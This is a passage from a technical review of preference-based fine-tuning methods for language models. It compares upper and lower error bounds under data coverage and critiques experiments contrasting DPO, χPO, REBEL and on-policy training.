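Pessimism can also act on the reward function directly. FREEHAND, the method in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. It then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference policy across these functions. If the true reward is among them, the chosen policy's true advantage is at least its worst-case advantage, which is at least the worst-case advantage of any comparison policy. The chosen policy's loss in reward relative to a comparison policy is therefore at most the amount by which one of the kept functions can undervalue the comparison policy's advantage. This amount is the reward-difference coefficient times the regression error, which falls like $1/\sqrt N$. Unlike χPO's guarantee, this one can exploit structure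 in the reward class. But the method is hard to compute because it has to search over all the kept reward functions for each candidate policy. Huang and colleagues argue that nobody can run such methods on language models without departing from the theory.

Gao and colleagues' REBEL algorithm avoids pessimism by collecting new data. The batch always includes the learned policy's own responses, so when the reward is fixed, the base distribution $\mu$ has to cover only the comparison policy. After $T$ rounds with a mean squared regression error of $\epsilon$, the best of the learned policies falls short of the comparison policy's reward by at most order $\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{C\epsilon}$, where $C$ is the maximum density ratio between the comparison policy and $\mu$. The number of pairs affects this bound only through $\epsilon$.

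χPO relies on a condition that real datasets often violate, namely that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ produced the pairs. If they came from other models, the chi-squared divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ no longer measures how far to trust the fitted reward, and the trainer may be unable to compute the probabilities that would. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which introduces a method called PEPO, is directed at this case.

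### The bounds side by side

The rates below hold the class, the penalty weight and the coverage coefficient fixed.

| Method | Quantity bounded | Coverage needed | Rate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNO (Rosset and colleagues) | Average squared TV to the target | Target and learned policy | $1/N$ | Exact win rates, bounded log-ratios |
| χPO (Huang and colleagues) | Reward lost against any policy | That policy | $1/\sqrt N$ with tuned $\beta$ | Bradley-Terry rewards, pairs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ |
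| General offline losses (Agarwal and colleagues) | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\hat\pi)$ | Target | $N^{-1/4}$ as printed, $N^{-1/2}$ after the cancellation | Realizability on every pair, curved loss |
| Pessimistic least squares, KL penalty (Zhao and colleagues) | Regularized reward lost | Target | $1/N$ | A valid uncertainty allowance for each response |
| Least squares, strongly convex penalty (Zhao and colleagues) | Regularized reward lost | None | $1/N$ | A target held close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by the penalty |
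| FREEHAND (*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*) | Reward lost against a chosen policy | That policy, relative to a reference | $1/\sqrt N$ | A search over all plausible rewards |
| REBEL (Gao and colleagues) | Reward lost by the best of $T$ policies | The comparison policy | $\sqrt{1/T}+\sqrt{\epsilon}$ | New samples and an accurate regression in every round |

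## Lower bounds and impossibility results

An upper bound proves that coverage is enough for one method to succeed, but a better method might need less. A *lower bound* limits how much better any method could be. It shows that, on some family of problems, every method, or every method of a stated kind, makes at least a certain error or needs at least a certain amount of data. Some of the results below apply to any method that learns from a fixed dataset, while others apply only to DPO and closely related methods.

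### Two rewards that the data cannot separate

Suppose a prompt has three responses, a, b and c, which are equally likely under the current policy $\pi_t$. The data contain only a and b, which both have reward 1/2. The reward of c is either 1 or 0. The labels have the same distribution in both cases, so the learner has to behave the same way in both. If the learner gives c probability $q$, it loses $(1-q)/2$ compared with the best policy when c has reward 1, and $q/2$ when c has reward 0. These two losses add up to 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more, however many pairs the learner has.

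A pessimistic learner would set $q=0$. It then loses nothing if $c$ is bad, and if $c$ is good it does worse only than policies that use $c$, which the data don't cover. This example therefore doesn't contradict guarantees based on single-policy coverage, since they only ensure that the learner matches covered policies.

Caution does not help with distance to the target, though. With $\eta=0.1$, the target gives c a probability of 98.7% if c is good and 0.3% if it is bad. The total variation distance between these targets is 0.98, so any learned policy is at least 0.49 away from one of them. A theorem like the DNO bound therefore needs coverage of the target, unless the policy class links c to a and b. (If the KL penalty were measured from the data-collecting policy, the target would never give c and the difficulty would disappear.)

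More often, the data contain the response, but in only a small fraction of pairs. Suppose the only responses are a and b, the data are sampled from $\pi_t$, which gives b 0.5% of the time, and the target gives each response half the time. About 1% of pairs then compare a with b. A million hard-labeled pairs contain about 10,000 such comparisons, enough to estimate the preference probability to within about 0.005 and the reward gap to within about 0.02. Dividing by $\eta=0.1$ gives an error of about 0.2 in the log-odds, so the target's share of b remains uncertain by about five percentage points.

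The squared distance in this example is about half of $C/(\eta^2N)$, where $C\approx 50$ is the DNO coefficient. The coverage factor and the $1/\eta^2$ in the upper bound therefore reflect a real difficulty when labels are noisy. If the labels were exact, one comparison of a and b would be enough to determine the gap, and the chance that 1,000 pairs include no such comparison is less than 1 in 20,000.

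### Why DPO needs coverage of every response

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a lower bound specific to DPO. They give DPO a generous head start by assuming that its implied reward has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. This includes the constant that comparisons can't reveal. In their counterexample, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ but never $y_3$, and the learned policy undervalues both covered responses by $\sqrt\varepsilon$:

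$$\pi(y_i) = e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}\,\pi^*(y_i)\ \text{ for } i=1,2, \qquad \pi(y_3) = 1-e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}.$$

This policy satisfies the assumption. But it sometimes gives $y_3$, so its KL divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is infinite and its regularized reward is $-\infty$.

The infinite penalty exaggerates the harm. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 9.5%, so it loses at most 9.5% of the reward range, not counting the penalty. The penalty is infinite only if $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero, which a language model with a softmax output never does. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gave $y_3$ a probability of $10^{-47}$, the penalty would be about 1, which is still as large as the full reward range of 0 to 1.

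A construction in their appendix is more troubling because it works even when every response has positive probability. Suppose $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives a response one time in 10,000, and the implied reward is too high by 10 on that response and correct everywhere else. The mean squared error is only 0.01. But at $\beta=0.1$, the error multiplies the odds of the response by $e^{100}$, so the learned policy gives that response almost every time.

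These results show that some policy can fit the data well and still be terrible, but not that training would find it. The DNO theorem excludes both constructions by assuming that log-ratios stay within $R_{\max}$. Song and colleagues object to assuming such a bound for DPO, because no natural class of policies satisfies it for every response. Such a bound is easier to justify for a separate reward model, since practitioners routinely clip or normalize the model's output.

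That difference is central to their comparison with standard RLHF, which fits a reward model $\hat r$ to the same comparisons and then trains the policy on its own samples. The new samples carry no human labels, so they add no information about which responses are good, but they make it possible to control the KL penalty, which is an average over the learned policy's responses. A policy that drifts towards $y_3$ will sample $y_3$, which raises the penalty, whereas DPO computes its loss only on pairs in the dataset.

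If $|\hat r|\le R'$, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is at most $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues bound the policy's loss by order $C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the largest density ratio of any policy within that KL distance. Their bound for DPO is of order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is the largest density ratio over all policies. They acknowledge that RLHF would also fail on the three-response counterexample if the reward model could output arbitrarily large values.

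The gap between the two coefficients is smaller than it looks. Let $p$ be the probability of the rarest response under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so that $C_{\mathrm{glo}}=1/p$. A policy that gives this response with probability $q$ and otherwise follows $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ has a KL divergence of at most $q\log(1/p)$. With a KL limit of $\kappa$, $q$ can be as large as $\kappa/\log(1/p)$, so

$$C_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa}{\log C_{\mathrm{glo}}}\,C_{\mathrm{glo}}.$$

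For $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\kappa$ is 20. For 500-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, $\log C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least 5,400. If $\log C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ equals 5,400, $C_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is at most 270 times smaller than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, a negligible reduction from $e^{5400}$.

Bounded rewards give stronger protection because they limit the policy's density ratio directly. The exact RLHF policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$, so this ratio never exceeds $e^{2R'/\beta}$, about 485 million here. That bound is far smaller than $e^{5400}$ but still too large for a useful guarantee, and it assumes exact policy optimization. Song and colleagues suggest a compromise called HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty estimated from unlabeled samples of the policy being trained.

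Shared features can remove the need to see every response. In another of their examples, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ have features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. The features change by the same amount from $y_1$ to $y_2$ as from $y_2$ to $y_3$, so if $y_2$ is better than $y_1$ by 4.5, a linear model predicts that $y_3$ is better than $y_2$ by another 4.5. DPO then correctly raises the probability of the unseen $y_3$ and lowers those of both responses in the data. (The printed reward makes $y_1$ the best response, but swapping its two coefficients gives the intended example.) DPO is often observed to lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and this example shows that the cause can be harmless. In the example that Huang and colleagues use to compare DPO with χPO, the same symptom comes from a harmful guess about an unseen response, so a trainer can't tell from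 the symptom alone whether something has gone wrong.

### General preferences and unseen opponents

Under Bradley-Terry preferences, χPO needs coverage of only the policy it competes with. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve the analogous result for general preferences, where the goal is a Nash equilibrium. Their proof uses one prompt with four responses. Responses a, b and c tie with one another. The data-collecting policy gives a and b with probability $1/C$ each and c otherwise, and it never gives d. The two possible worlds differ only in how d fares:

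| | a against d | b against d | c against d |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Tie | d always wins | c always wins |
| World 2 | d always wins | Tie | d always wins |

Always answering a is an equilibrium policy in World 1 because nothing beats a, and always answering b is one in World 2. The data cover both policies with a density ratio of $C$, which can be as small as 2. But every label in the data is a coin flip in either world, so the learner can't distinguish the two worlds.

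Let $\pi$ be any policy the learner might return. Its duality gaps in the two worlds are

$$G_1 = 2\max\{\pi(b)-\pi(c),\,\pi(d),\,0\}, \qquad G_2 = 2\big(\pi(a)+\pi(c)\big).$$

A maximum is at least the average of any two of its entries, so $G_1\ge\pi(b)-\pi(c)+\pi(d)$. Adding $G_2$ gives

$$G_1+G_2 \;\ge\; 2\pi(a)+\pi(b)+\pi(c)+\pi(d) \;=\; 1+\pi(a) \;\ge\; 1.$$

One of the gaps is therefore at least 1/2, which means that some opponent beats the policy at least 62.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues state a weaker constant of 1/8. (Their printed case analysis omits policies for which $\pi(a)+\pi(c)$ lies between 1/4 and 1/2. Lowering the threshold of the first case to 1/4 repairs it.)

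Pessimism fails here because no response is safe in both worlds. With an ordinary reward, a learner that ignores d loses only the reward d might have brought, but in a game an opponent can play d even if the learner has no data on it. The result confirms the conjecture of Gao and colleagues that general preferences require broader coverage. Earlier constructions for Markov games did not settle the question because they lack the symmetry of preferences, under which the probabilities that $y$ beats $y'$ and that $y'$ beats $y$ sum to 1.

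How much more coverage is enough? Huang and colleagues give an answer for an iterative version of χPO, which first fits a preference model to the $n$ labeled pairs and then trains a policy by self-play on $m$ unlabeled pairs. Let $e_n$ be the error from fitting the preference model, which falls like $1/\sqrt n$, and $e_m$ the error from the self-play regressions, which falls like $1/\sqrt m$. The duality gap is then at most of order

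$$\min_{C\ge1}\big\{\mathrm{subopt}(\hat\pi,C) + C\,(e_n+e_m)\big\}.$$

The term $\mathrm{subopt}(\hat\pi,C)$ compares the strongest opponent of $\hat\pi$ with the strongest covered opponent, meaning one whose chi-squared divergence from the data-collecting policy is at most $C$ on every prompt. The term is small if some covered opponent exploits $\hat\pi$ nearly as well as the best opponent does, so the data don't have to cover every policy. In the four-response example, only d exploits $\hat\pi$ and all covered opponents tie with $\hat\pi$, so this term accounts for the whole failure. Like the DNO coefficient, the term depends on $\hat\pi$, so a trainer can't check in advance that it is small.

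The one-round DNO theorem is unaffected because the opponent within a round is the known policy $\pi_t$. But DNO and similar methods aim for an equilibrium over many rounds, and a single fixed dataset that covers only the equilibrium policy is not enough to learn it.

DNO collects new pairs in each round, so the impossibility result doesn't strictly apply, but the new pairs have to include the dangerous opponent. Suppose that in World 2 the current policy almost always answers c and gives d one time in a million. At $\eta=0.1$, each exact update multiplies the odds of d by about 148, so after three updates d would have about three quarters of the probability. But a batch of 10,000 pairs has only a 2% chance of containing d. The practical version of DNO adds responses from a stronger teacher, but these solve the problem only if the teacher produces d.

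### Fixed data against repeated on-policy collection

Kim and colleagues quantify how much a learner gains from collecting new preference pairs, assuming Bradley-Terry preferences and linear softmax policies. Let $R$ be an upper bound on the distance between the base model's parameters and the target's, let $C(r)$ be the paper's local coverage coefficient at distance $r$ from the target, and let $C = C(R)$.

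Their lower bound applies to every method that learns from $n$ pairs drawn from the base model. The construction has $d$ responses with one feature each. The target is nearly uniform, but the base model strongly favors one response and makes the others equally rare. Even the best estimator then has a worst-case error of at least order

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi)\big] \;\gtrsim\; \min\left\{\frac{C}{n},\,\frac1{d^2}\right\}.$$

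An offline learner needs at least order $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs to bring its parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the target's. As in the example with 0.5% coverage, most pairs contain no information about the rare responses.

On-policy DPO alternates between sampling a batch from its latest policy and fitting the batch. If the current error is $r_k$, the next error satisfies roughly

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{R^2\,C(r_k)}{n},$$

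leaving out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the features. In the lower-bound construction $C(r)$ grows like $e^r$. With $R=7$ and batches of 2,200 pairs, the error falls from 7 to 4.9, 1.8, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.16 over five rounds. Using all 11,000 pairs from the base model in a single round gives an error of 2.2 by the same formula. Early batches mainly improve coverage. Once coverage is good, label noise is what limits accuracy.

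The on-policy learner needs a total of order

$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Kim and colleagues call the improvement an exponential separation in overhead, meaning that $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ replaces $1/\varepsilon^2$ as the factor that multiplies $C$. The total itself still grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, since perfect coverage doesn't remove label noise. For $R=7$ and $C=1{,}100$, with all constants set to 1, the formulas give:

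| Parameter error $\varepsilon$ | Offline pairs | On-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 2,140 |
| 0.1 | 110,000 | 4,900 |
| 0.01 | 11 million | 490,000 |

Repeated collection has no advantage when a rough answer is enough, and its advantage levels off at $C/R^2$, about 22 in this example, as the required precision increases. Kim and colleagues also show that if $C(r)$ grows fast enough with $r$, the learner can shrink its batches as coverage improves and finish with one large batch. The total is then roughly the first batch size plus the last.

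The separation relies on several conditions. The KL weight must be about $1/R$, which keeps the true rewards bounded, and the number of features can grow at most polynomially in $R$. The target must vary in every feature direction and, unlike DNO's, stay fixed throughout. The lower bound is for a badly skewed base model, so the disadvantage of staying offline can be much smaller when the base model already covers the target.

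Their G-optimal design removes the dependence on $C$. It is part of a two-round hybrid method that draws half of each batch from the design and half from the current policy. For each prompt, the design minimizes the largest uncertainty in any response's predicted score. Because comparisons give information only about differences between responses, the calculation subtracts the average feature vector from each response's features. A second optimization sets how often to use each prompt.

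In the first round, the half of the samples drawn from the design gives information about every feature direction, so the first learned policy covers the target well even if the base model did not. In the second round, samples from that policy reduce the errors that matter for the target. The batch size is of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error weighted by how much the target varies in each direction.

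Half of these data could come from an offline dataset. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which covers only pairs sampled from the base model. Choosing informative responses can therefore provide much of the benefit of collecting data repeatedly. For a language model, though, computing the design would require searching over all responses to every prompt, which is impractical.

### Coverage of trajectories or of single steps

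In problems with many steps, one can measure coverage for complete trajectories or for each action in each state. The second measure is the *state-action coefficient*

$$C_{sa}(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)},$$

where $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$. Suppose a task has 20 steps, with two actions at each step, and the data choose every action by a coin flip. A policy that always follows one particular sequence has $C_{sa}=2$, although only about one trajectory in a million follows that sequence throughout.

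*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* contains a lower bound showing that single-step coverage is not enough in its setting. But Ren and Xie (2026) obtain a guarantee from single-step coverage in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* Their pessimistic algorithm learns from preferences between trajectories of $H$ steps and loses at most order $H^2\sqrt{C_{sa}(\pi^*)/n}$ in total reward, up to logarithmic factors and constants of the preference model.

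The lower bound allows the reward to be any function of the whole trajectory, whereas Ren and Xie assume that it is a sum of single-step rewards and that their reward class contains those step rewards. Suppose a trajectory has 20 steps, each with one correct action. If the reward is the number of correct actions, a learner can compare the average reward of trajectories with and without a given action. With 300 scored trajectories, it identifies all 20 correct actions with probability above 99.9%. If a trajectory instead earns 1 for getting every step right and 0 otherwise, nearly all trajectories earn 0, and the learner gets almost no information from them. Ren and Xie prove that any learner then needs order $2^H$ trajectories, even with known transitions and $C_{sa}\le2$. For $H=20$, a learner needs at least 262,144 scored trajectories under their bound to bring its expected loss below 1/8.

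**How the data were collected.** Ren and Xie also assume that the data-collecting policy is *Markov*, meaning that its choice depends only on the current state. Without this assumption, additive rewards are not enough. Suppose there are two steps with a single state at each, and the data contain only left-left and right-right, half the time each. Under one reward function, going left first and going right second each earn 1. Under another, going right first and going left second each earn 1. Both trajectories in the data earn 1 under either function, so they are equally likely to be preferred and the comparisons can't show which function is correct. But left-right earns 2 under the first function and 0 under the second, even though $C_{sa}$ is only 2. A Markov policy that chose left half the time at each step would also have produced left-right and right-left.

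The algorithm estimates future reward by working backwards from the last step. Ren and Xie assume that the class of value functions can represent these estimates and is *complete*, meaning that one backward step from any function in the class, with any candidate reward, gives another function in the class. These conditions let the proof change measure one step at a time instead of multiplying ratios along a trajectory.

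The stated rate for preferences also treats the comparison model as fixed, although longer trajectories can have larger reward gaps. At a gap of 20, the slope of the logistic function is about $2\times10^{-9}$, so hard labels carry very little information about the size of the gap. For numerical scores instead of preferences, Ren and Xie prove a matching lower bound of order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ on the number of trajectories needed for a loss of $\varepsilon$. They say the bounds also match in their dependence on coverage, but the lower bound holds $C_{sa}$ at 2 or less, so it can't establish that dependence.

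For a language model writing one response, state-action coverage is no easier to satisfy than coverage of complete responses. The state is the prompt plus all tokens so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it. The state-action ratio at the last token is therefore the density ratio of the complete response, and the ratio for a shorter prefix never exceeds the largest of these. State-action coverage can be much easier to satisfy only when different histories lead to the same state, as when a robot reaches the same position by two routes.

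## Experiments that vary coverage, sampling or the loss

Researchers can test an error bound by changing one part of training and checking whether the learned policy gets worse when the bound increases. In preference learning, they can change the loss, the penalty or the source of the response pairs. Several tests use TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that human judges compared. The usual score is a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a judge, normally another language model, prefers the trained model's response to that of a fixed baseline.

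### Squared loss against logistic loss

Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on TL;DR summaries, then trained it on preference pairs for 20,000 steps of 32 pairs each. They tested every combination of two losses and two normalizing policies. The losses were DPO's logistic loss and the squared loss $(\beta z-1)^2$, where $z$ is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. The normalizing policies were the fine-tuned model and the constant 1, which removes the normalization. All runs used the same data, optimizer and small extra KL penalty. A Gemini 1.0 Ultra judge compared the summaries with those of the starting model. The plots have 95% error bands, but the paper doesn't state the number of runs.

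Both losses improved the model at a similar pace at first. The logistic runs peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared-loss runs kept their gains to the end. The log-probabilities of winners and losers fell under both losses, but much faster under the logistic one.

All four runs used the same pairs, so this tests the boundedness and curvature terms in the bound, not coverage. Agarwal and colleagues report a curvature at the end of training of 0.00066 for the logistic loss and 2.0 for the squared loss, a ratio of about 3,000. Both numbers are second derivatives with respect to $\beta z$. The theorem needs them with respect to $z$, which multiplies each by $\beta^2$, so at $\beta=0.1$ the logistic figure should be 0.0000066. The squared-loss figures also don't fit the stated $\beta$ of 0.5. At that $\beta$, their average $z$ of 4.7 implies a loss of at least 1.8,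 which is higher than the loss of 1 at which training from the reference policy starts. A $\beta$ of 0.1 would fit. None of this changes the ordering, which matches the theorem's prediction.

The theorem doesn't predict the rise before the collapse, because it describes the policy that minimizes the loss over the whole policy class, and the optimizer is still far from that policy after 2,000 steps. The peak fits the theory only if we treat early stopping as a restriction to a smaller class.

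Normalizing by the reference policy consistently helped the squared loss. The measured constants can't explain this, since they hardly differ between the two versions (4.7 against 4.9 for the average difference, and the same curvature). A likelier reason is that without normalization, the regression fits $\log\pi$ itself to the preferences, so the target no longer favors responses that are likely under the reference policy. With the logistic loss, the two versions did about equally well against the starting model. In a direct comparison, the judge slightly preferred the unnormalized version early on and strongly preferred the normalized one after about 5,000 steps, but by then both had collapsed.

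The evaluation prompt described the judge as an expert who prefers "very short and high quality summaries", so a method could score higher just by writing shorter summaries, for reasons unrelated to the theory.

### χPO against DPO

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, starting from the same Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and using the same learning rate. They varied $\beta$ and the number of passes over the data (epochs), and GPT-4o judged the results. These are the win rates in percent, with standard errors over three random seeds:

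| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The theory predicts DPO's collapse at the small $\beta$. With rewards between 0 and 1, DPO's target can multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{200}$ at this $\beta$, while χPO's target can multiply it by at most 201.

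But the same $\beta$ imposes a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, so the rows don't compare equally regularized policies. Huang and colleagues found that χPO's policy stayed much closer to the reference model in KL. With each method at its best setting, the result is 56.5 against 55.8, well within the standard errors. The experiment therefore shows that χPO tolerates a badly chosen $\beta$ and too much training. It doesn't show that χPO reaches a better policy when these settings are chosen well, which is the theory's harder claim (that no choice of $\beta$ fixes DPO). Testing that claim would take more values of $\beta$ for DPO, especially larger ones, or a comparison at equal KL. Huang and colleagues also describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of $\beta$, but the two values in the table differ by a factor of ten.

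In the table, χPO does better with the larger $\beta$ after one epoch and with the smaller $\beta$ after four. The χPO theorem is compatible with either order, because $\beta$ trades off a bias term against an overoptimization term and either could dominate. The theorem also doesn't include the number of epochs, so the table can't separate the effects of the two terms.

### Fresh pairs against repeated pairs

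Kim and colleagues tested their prediction that a learner benefits from sampling new pairs from its latest policy. On TL;DR, a Pythia model with roughly a billion parameters generated two summaries per post, and a larger reward model labeled them. On-policy DPO generated and labeled new pairs in each of five rounds, while off-policy DPO trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. Both used the same reward model, KL weight (0.1) and batch size. In curves averaged over five runs, on-policy training kept improving, while off-policy training leveled off early and got worse after the first epoch.

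The comparison changes both coverage and the amount of data, because the on-policy learner sees five times as many distinct labeled pairs. Even if coverage stayed the same, the extra pairs would cut a squared-error bound proportional to $C/N$ to a fifth. The experiment lacks a control learner that also gets new pairs in every round, but always from the starting model. If this control matched on-policy DPO, the advantage would come from the amount of data, and if it did worse, better coverage would be the natural explanation.

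In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat with four methods. The scores below are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The starting model scores 32.0. *Preference distillation* trains on soft labels computed from reward differences, while REBEL regresses on the differences themselves. *Calibrated reward distillation* modifies REBEL by subtracting from the reward what the policy has already learned.

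| Method | Repeated pairs, last epoch | Fresh pairs, round 1 | Fresh pairs, round 3 | Fresh pairs, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 (epoch 3) | 39.8 | 45.4 | not run |
| Preference distillation | 36.5 (epoch 3) | 37.9 | 44.0 | not run |
| REBEL | 33.9 (epoch 5) | 40.8 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
| Calibrated reward distillation | not reported | 39.0 | 42.7 | 44.1 |

Every method tested in both versions scores 4 to 9 points higher with fresh pairs at the end of training. The table has no standard errors, and the numbers of pairs are again unequal.

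The distillation runs are also relevant to the prediction that a policy learns faster from exact reward differences than from labels that give only the winner of each pair. The theorem behind this prediction measures coverage by *mean absolute deviation*. Its coefficient is the smallest $C$ such that, for any error, the mean absolute deviation under the target is at most $C$ times the mean absolute deviation under the data. This measure suits noiseless labels because a policy that matches $n$ exact differences can be wrong on only about $1/n$ of all pairs. If its errors are bounded, their average size is then of order $1/n$, while their root mean square is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem gives an error of order $1/n$ for distillation, plus any error from the reward model, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for DPO.

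Preference distillation scores 4.8 points below DPO on repeated pairs and 1.5 points below it after three rounds of fresh pairs. This is weak evidence against the theorem, because the theorem concerns distance to a target, not benchmark scores. It is also unclear how noisy DPO's labels were. If the higher-scoring response always won, distillation had no randomness to remove.

Kim and colleagues also predicted REBEL's decline after round 3. REBEL penalizes distance from the previous policy, so with a fixed reward each exact update adds to the last one, and the policy drifts towards always giving the highest-scoring response. But the settings used don't fit this explanation well. The KL weight was $10^{-6}$ in the first round, $10^{-4}$ in the second and $10^{-2}$ from then on. Exact updates would multiply the reward by the sum of the inverse weights, which is 1,010,100 after three rounds,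 and the last two rounds add only 200. If the updates had been exact, the collapse should have come in round 1. The real updates must have been far from exact, and the 0.9-point fall has no standard error and may have another cause.

### One regression, several sources of data

A cleaner way to test sampling is to keep the regression target fixed and change only where the responses come from. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, do this for mathematical problems, where a program checks the answers and no preference pairs are necessary. Their loss for a single response is

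$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}+\log\hat Z(x)\right]^2.$$

This loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the formula for the target policy, with the normalizing constant replaced by an estimate $\hat Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over 24 responses from the reference model. Poor coverage can make this estimate inaccurate too. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 79% chance that none of the 24 responses is correct. $\hat Z$ is then too low, which makes the regression's target probability too high for every response to that problem.

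As with preference pairs, the regression can use responses from any policy, but Cheng and colleagues note that the source still determines which responses the learner sees and how much weight they get. They report these averages over four benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training data | Answers correct | Problems solved at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from a stronger model and reference responses | 38.3% | 55.8% |
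| Latest policy only | 41.8% | 63.0% |
| Reference responses, latest policy and earlier policies | 42.7% | 64.6% |
| All of these | 44.6% | 68.5% |

The third row beats the second, so discarding old responses to stay strictly on-policy doesn't help here. This agrees with the bounds, in which a larger $N$ can make up for somewhat worse coverage. The benefit of adding demonstrations is harder to explain by density ratios. Among correct answers, the target still puts more probability on those that are likely under the reference model. A stronger model's solutions may be rare under both the target and the reference model, in which case they add little to the coverage of the target. They could still help if what the model learns from them generalizes to other responses.

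The reported error bars call for caution because they are narrower than random sampling alone should produce. On AIME25, a benchmark of 30 competition problems with 32 sampled answers each, the standard deviation over five training seeds is about 0.05 percentage points. That would mean five separately trained models got the same number of the 960 answers right, give or take one.

### Reweighting old pairs

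If the trouble with old pairs is that they come from the wrong distribution, one could try to correct for it with weights. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply the loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training. On average, the weighted loss on pairs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ equals the unweighted loss on pairs from $\pi$. The learner has to treat the weights as constants when it computes gradients. Otherwise it could lower its loss by moving probability away from every response in the data.

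Nguyen and colleagues start from the fact that, near $z=0$, DPO's loss is approximately a linear term that favors the winner plus a multiple of $z^2$. On pairs from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL penalty. On pairs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, it does so only while the current policy is close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They check this in an example with four responses, a reference policy of $(0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3)$ and rewards of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. As $\beta$ decreases from 1 to 0.05, the unweighted gradient turns away from the KL gradient and can point in an opposing direction, while the weighted gradient stays closely aligned with it. For language models, they report that the weights reduce overoptimization, especially when regularization is weak.

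The weights do not remove the need for coverage, though. Their average under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 1, and the average of their squares is $(C^\pi)^2$, where $C^\pi$ is the average density ratio from the χPO theorem. By the usual rule for weighted samples, $N$ pairs are then worth about $N/(C^\pi)^2$. In the four-response example, the target at $\beta=1$ has $C^\pi=1.12$, so 10,000 pairs are worth about 8,000. At $\beta=0.1$ the coefficient is 9.4 and the same pairs are worth about 114. Poor coverage has turned from bias into variance. Nguyen and colleagues limit the variance by capping the weights, which brings some of the bias back. (The printed formula takes the larger of the weight and a constant, which sets a floor. The text makes clear that they mean a cap.)

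### Why does online training do better?

According to the summary by Nguyen and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found in 2024 that online and offline methods both deteriorate as they move away from the reference policy, and that offline methods deteriorate more. The theorems suggest coverage as the explanation, but Tang and colleagues concluded that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference. This is evidence against the simple view that offline datasets lack good responses. It is weaker evidence against the theorems, because the DNO coefficient depends on where the learned policy puts its probability as well as on the dataset.

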